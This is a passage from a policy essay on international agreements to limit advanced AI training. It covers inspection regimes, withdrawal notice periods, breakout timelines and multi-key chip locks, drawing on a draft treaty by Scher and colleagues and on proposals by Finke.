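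Disclosure depends on evaluators being willing to complain. An evaluator that hopes to return may describe a bad experience politely, or agree that the work had reached a natural end. A rule like the European one that limits the grounds for dismissing an auditor would help more during a dispute, but a regulator would have to enforce it. Until such a law exists, an evaluator could ask for a longer minimum term and a commitment to preserve its evidence, and refuse to start without them. METR may be well enough known to insist on this, but a new organisation seeking its first invitation probably isn't.

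## Ending inspections under an agreement between states on AI

No agreement between states limits the development of advanced AI, so no government has AI inspectors to expel. The United States and China have only begun to discuss the risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

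The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

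None of these announcements mentions inspections. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents at most. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones were serious enough to share. A government could easily abandon even this arrangement by no longer reporting, and the other side couldn't tell whether it was hiding incidents or had none.

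Researchers have gone much further than the diplomats and drafted agreements with inspectors in them.

### What inspectors would check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in as many other countries as they could.

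The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would face no controls.

Inspectors would have several jobs:

- They would keep track of AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.
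- They would watch the factories that make AI chips and follow new chips until someone installs them in a declared facility.
- They would check whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or only running an existing one. With today's technology this probably requires continuing physical access.
- They would approve medium-sized training runs. The developer would hand over its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.
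- They would look for banned research, partly by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

If the inspectors had to leave, satellites and intelligence services could still find the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

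But finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. From outside, a site training a banned model could look much like one answering customers' questions. New START had a similar weakness, since satellites could count Russia's missiles but not the warheads on them. A state would need time to load extra warheads onto its missiles, but it could switch a data centre to a banned training run by loading different software.

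Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept it as a member. The draft proposes that Taiwan accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The new arrangement would need its own exit terms, or inspections of the most important chip factories could end under different rules from all the others.

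### How a member could block inspections without leaving

The draft lets the United States and China keep inspectors out of suspicious sites without leaving the agreement. An Executive Council, which initially consists of those two countries, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote.

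The two governments would have other ways to obstruct inspections. The council adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body that coordinates inspections, and each member can veto that body's decisions. The inspected state must also approve the members of a challenge inspection team. A government could use these powers to weaken the inspections for years without announcing that it wanted them to end.

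Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that relies on its own intelligence services. Their draft agreement also protects whistleblowers and obliges members to offer them asylum. Neither government could veto what the other learned from intelligence or whistleblowers, but either could still keep inspectors from confirming it.

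A quota for challenge inspections would work better than a vote. The draft already limits them to 20 a year in any one country. If the United States and China could each use a fixed share of those without asking permission, the system would resemble New START, under which each side chose its own 18 inspections a year. Some inspections would be wasted on sites where nothing was wrong, but no government could lawfully block them.

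Another option is to let anomalies trigger inspections automatically. Examples might include serial numbers that don't match the register, or a data centre using far more electricity than its declared work requires. No government would then have to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations is one reason members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never requested a challenge inspection.

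The difficulty is false alarms. If a country has 500 declared facilities, and each has a 1% chance every month of producing a harmless anomaly, there would be about 60 unnecessary inspections a year, three times the draft's limit. Inspectors could resolve most of the anomalies by asking for records first, but a government that wanted to leave the agreement could cite the false alarms as evidence of harassment.

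### Finke's exit clause

Finke considers a simpler agreement, in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. A few countries with weaker AI industries stay outside. He recommends these terms:

1. The agreement first runs for five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit, which must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
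2. The members decide whether to accept those conditions.
3. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
4. A member can withdraw earlier only because of extraordinary events, and must give four months' notice.

The first three terms are there because nobody yet knows how to write a good test for when advanced AI is safe enough to develop. Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely because he assumes that a country outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. If no outside country had that chance, he would leave the clause out. He thinks withdrawal clauses preserve sovereignty but are a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, and he notes that governments have disagreed about whether particular withdrawals were legitimate.

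The fixed term also lets a government that is unhappy in the fourth year wait and refuse an extension, without having to claim that anything extraordinary has happened. Finke recognises that AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for larger training runs. It would be safer for the limit and the inspections to continue after five years unless the members agreed to end them, though fewer governments might then join.

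#### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from a hypothetical emergency in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members want to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power is 12 months, but one company finished a leading facility in around four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the outsider's data centre was ready.

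Four months is therefore the longest a worried member could safely wait before leaving. It isn't an estimate of how long the remaining members would need to respond. If they needed six months, no single notice period would protect both them and the departing member.

However, an outsider that was catching up would threaten all the members, so they could raise the limit together and keep the inspectors. A member would need to withdraw only if some of the others refused. Finke's emergency is therefore a fairly weak reason for letting one member end inspections, but a good reason for having a procedure to change the limit quickly.

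Finke also suggests that such an emergency might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. But the Convention requires that the parties did not foresee the change, which would be hard to argue if the treaty had an exit clause for such an emergency. A member would then have to rely on the exit clause, which is a reason to draft it carefully.

### How quickly a departing state could act

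A member with large data centres could remove the inspectors and break the limit without building anything first, because it could train on chips it already owned.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need about three hours. The table extends this calculation to larger training runs and shows how soon a state could finish one after announcing its exit.

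| Training run | Time on 100,000 H100s | Finished if access and limits hold for 120 days | Finished if the state ignores the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | 3 hours | Day 120 | Same day |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | Day 132 | Day 12 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 117 days | Day 237 | Day 117 |

These times are probably too short for a state that hasn't trained a large model in years, because its first attempts might fail and large groups of chips are harder to use efficiently. A state with more than 100,000 H100s could be faster. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, so it is unclear which row matters most.

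The time other governments need depends on how they plan to respond. Building a new data centre to match the departing state would take four to 12 months, based on the construction times that Finke cites. Diplomacy can be faster, but the Security Council took 60 days to call on North Korea to comply after it gave notice of withdrawal in 1993.

If the departing state honours a four-month notice period, the other states have time for diplomacy and could just about complete a data centre at the record pace. If construction takes 12 months, they would need about eight months' notice to be ready before the largest run in the table finished, and nearly a year's notice for the smaller ones. If the departing state ignores the notice period, the largest run would finish slightly before the others could complete a data centre, even at the record pace. The two smaller runs would finish well before sixty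 days of diplomacy had ended.

A rival with its own large data centres could respond much sooner by starting a banned training run itself. That threat might deter a state from leaving. But if the rival carried it out, both countries would be racing to build the AI they had agreed not to build. A notice period is useful mainly because it gives the parties a chance to settle the dispute before the withdrawal takes effect, as American negotiators did with North Korea in 1993.

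#### What a state could do during the notice period

Even a state that obeyed the limits until the last day could use the notice period to write code, collect data and hire researchers. It could then start its training run within minutes of the period ending. The notice period would delay the run without shortening it.

Drafters could reduce this advantage by freezing deliveries of new chips to a state that has given notice, or by making it switch off some of its data centres. A freeze would fit easily into the draft by Scher and colleagues, which already requires approval for every transfer of AI chips. The draft also lets the council limit the number of chips made each year, specifically to keep members from building up stocks that would help them after withdrawing.

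Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout too fast. If the members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a departing state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They did not propose this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough, but the times in the table suggest that this depends heavily on governments acting quickly.

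Notice of withdrawal also does not stop a training run that has already started in secret. At the efficiency assumed above, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the draft's limit in 12 days, and 100 would pass it in about four months. A state could train its model before announcing its withdrawal. Only inspections of undeclared sites would help, and the United States and China could veto those.

#### Why the notice period may need to grow

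Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount required falls by a factor of three each year. Finke's proposed agreement would limit only computing power, so this progress could continue under it.

A model that took 117 days to train at the start of Finke's agreement would then take 39 days after one year, 13 days after two, and about half a day after five. The trend may not last that long, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban the relevant research to try to stop it. But while it does last, a notice period that relied partly on slow training would protect the other members less each year. They would need to review the period's length regularly, or choose a period long enough to work even if training took no time.

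### Chips that need several keys

The timing would be less worrying if a state that expelled inspectors could no longer use its AI chips. Under a proposal that Finke attributes to papers by Aarne and Petrie and by Scher and Thiergart, members would hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware. Any member could stop another's AI development by withholding the key it held. Finke doesn't assume this technology will exist, and his four-month notice period is meant to work without it.

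Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence signed with the keys of several governments. If a state barred inspectors, the other governments would refuse to sign its next licence. The inspectors' loss of access would trigger the penalty, even if the state never formally withdrew from the agreement. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites while remaining in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

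The length of each licence would determine how much computing a state could do after expelling the inspectors. A state that had just received a 30-day licence could still complete the 12-day run in the table. With a one-day licence, it could perform at most about 9 × 10^24 operations on 100,000 H100s before the chips stopped. That is nine times the draft's limit but less than a tenth of the 12-day run. But with one-day licences, a technical fault or a brief quarrel could shut down a country's data centres within a day.

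Shared keys could also reward a state for leaving lawfully. It would gain full control of its chips at the end of the notice period if it admitted inspectors throughout, but its chips would stop working if it barred them earlier. Most penalties for leaving make it more tempting to break the agreement instead, but this one would fall only on states that broke it. However, the other members would have to give up their keys to a state they might by then distrust deeply.

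#### Whether the locks would hold

Reliable controls built into chips aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and say they know of no significant progress since. Producing enough new chips with these controls, or adding them to old ones, would take more time. Scher and colleagues think existing chips could be converted in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

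That estimate is for controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat without being caught. A state that had openly expelled the inspectors would no longer care about being caught, and could put its best engineers to work on the chips in its own laboratories. Shared keys might then delay the state rather than stop it. A delay of several months would still be useful, since it would have the same effect as a longer notice period, but other governments couldn't know in advance how long the locks would last.

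#### Sovereignty, coercion and security

The strongest objection to shared keys is that they would give foreign governments power over a country that was obeying the rules. Hospitals, banks and armed forces may come to depend on AI, and few governments would want a rival to be able to switch it off. A state can send ordinary inspectors home in an emergency, but with shared keys it would need its rivals' cooperation to keep its computers running.

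A government might also withhold its key to win an unrelated dispute. The United States and China already use technology in this way. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said China was buying few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. A government trying to depend less on American hardware is unlikely to welcome hardware that needs an American key.

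Rules about how many keys a chip needs could limit this power. Suppose the United States, China and an international body each hold one key.

- If a chip needs all three, any one of the holders can stop it.
- If it needs any two, neither government can stop the other's chips as long as the international body keeps signing. But the international body would then decide whether a departing state could go on using its chips, and both governments would try hard to control it.

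The keys would also be valuable to thieves and hackers. Someone who stole enough of them could run chips without permission, and someone who destroyed them could shut down data centres across a country. Backup keys would reduce the risk of such a shutdown but make theft easier.

These objections make shared keys hard to accept on all AI chips in the near future. Shared keys would be easier to accept on a limited number of chips that a country used only for large training runs, because losing those chips wouldn't interrupt hospitals or banks. But the country could then try a banned run on its other chips, so inspectors would still have to watch those.

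### Whether closer monitoring makes states want to leave

Shared keys and resident inspectors would give the members more confidence in each other, but closer monitoring usually exposes more secrets. Coe and Vaynman saw this tradeoff as the main obstacle to arms control, and the problem could be worse for AI. Reading the code used to train an AI model could help a rival train a better one, whereas knowing how many warheads a missile carries doesn't help another country build missiles.

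Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to submit all its code and data. Inspectors couldn't take storage devices away and might have to read sensitive material under supervision, but the technical body would share everything it received with both the United States and China. The researchers list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

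The country in the lead would have more to lose. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese inspectors could learn enough to cut that lead to three months by the time the agreement ended, the United States might want to leave early to protect its remaining lead. China might also be more inclined to leave once it had learned what it could.

Better technology could weaken this argument. Scher and colleagues expect that controls built into chips would allow fewer inspections. Ideally, such a control would show only whether a chip was training a large model, without revealing the code. The missile sensor that American officials devised for the INF Treaty worked on the same principle. Until AI has an equivalent, the members could reduce their exposure by having the technical body report only whether a training run complied. But each government would then have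 to trust the body's judgment, and the draft gives both countries the underlying information because they don't trust each other.

Counting chips reveals much less about how a company trains its models, but it does let rivals learn where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want members to gather their chips into fewer places, partly so that the others could disable them more easily if necessary. This should discourage cheating. It could also make a lawful exit dangerous, since a state that gave four months' notice would give its rivals that long to attack data centres whose locations it had already declared. A state that feared this would have a reason to expel the inspectors without warning and start training at once. A promise not to attack declared sites during the notice period would reduce the fear if the departing state believed it.
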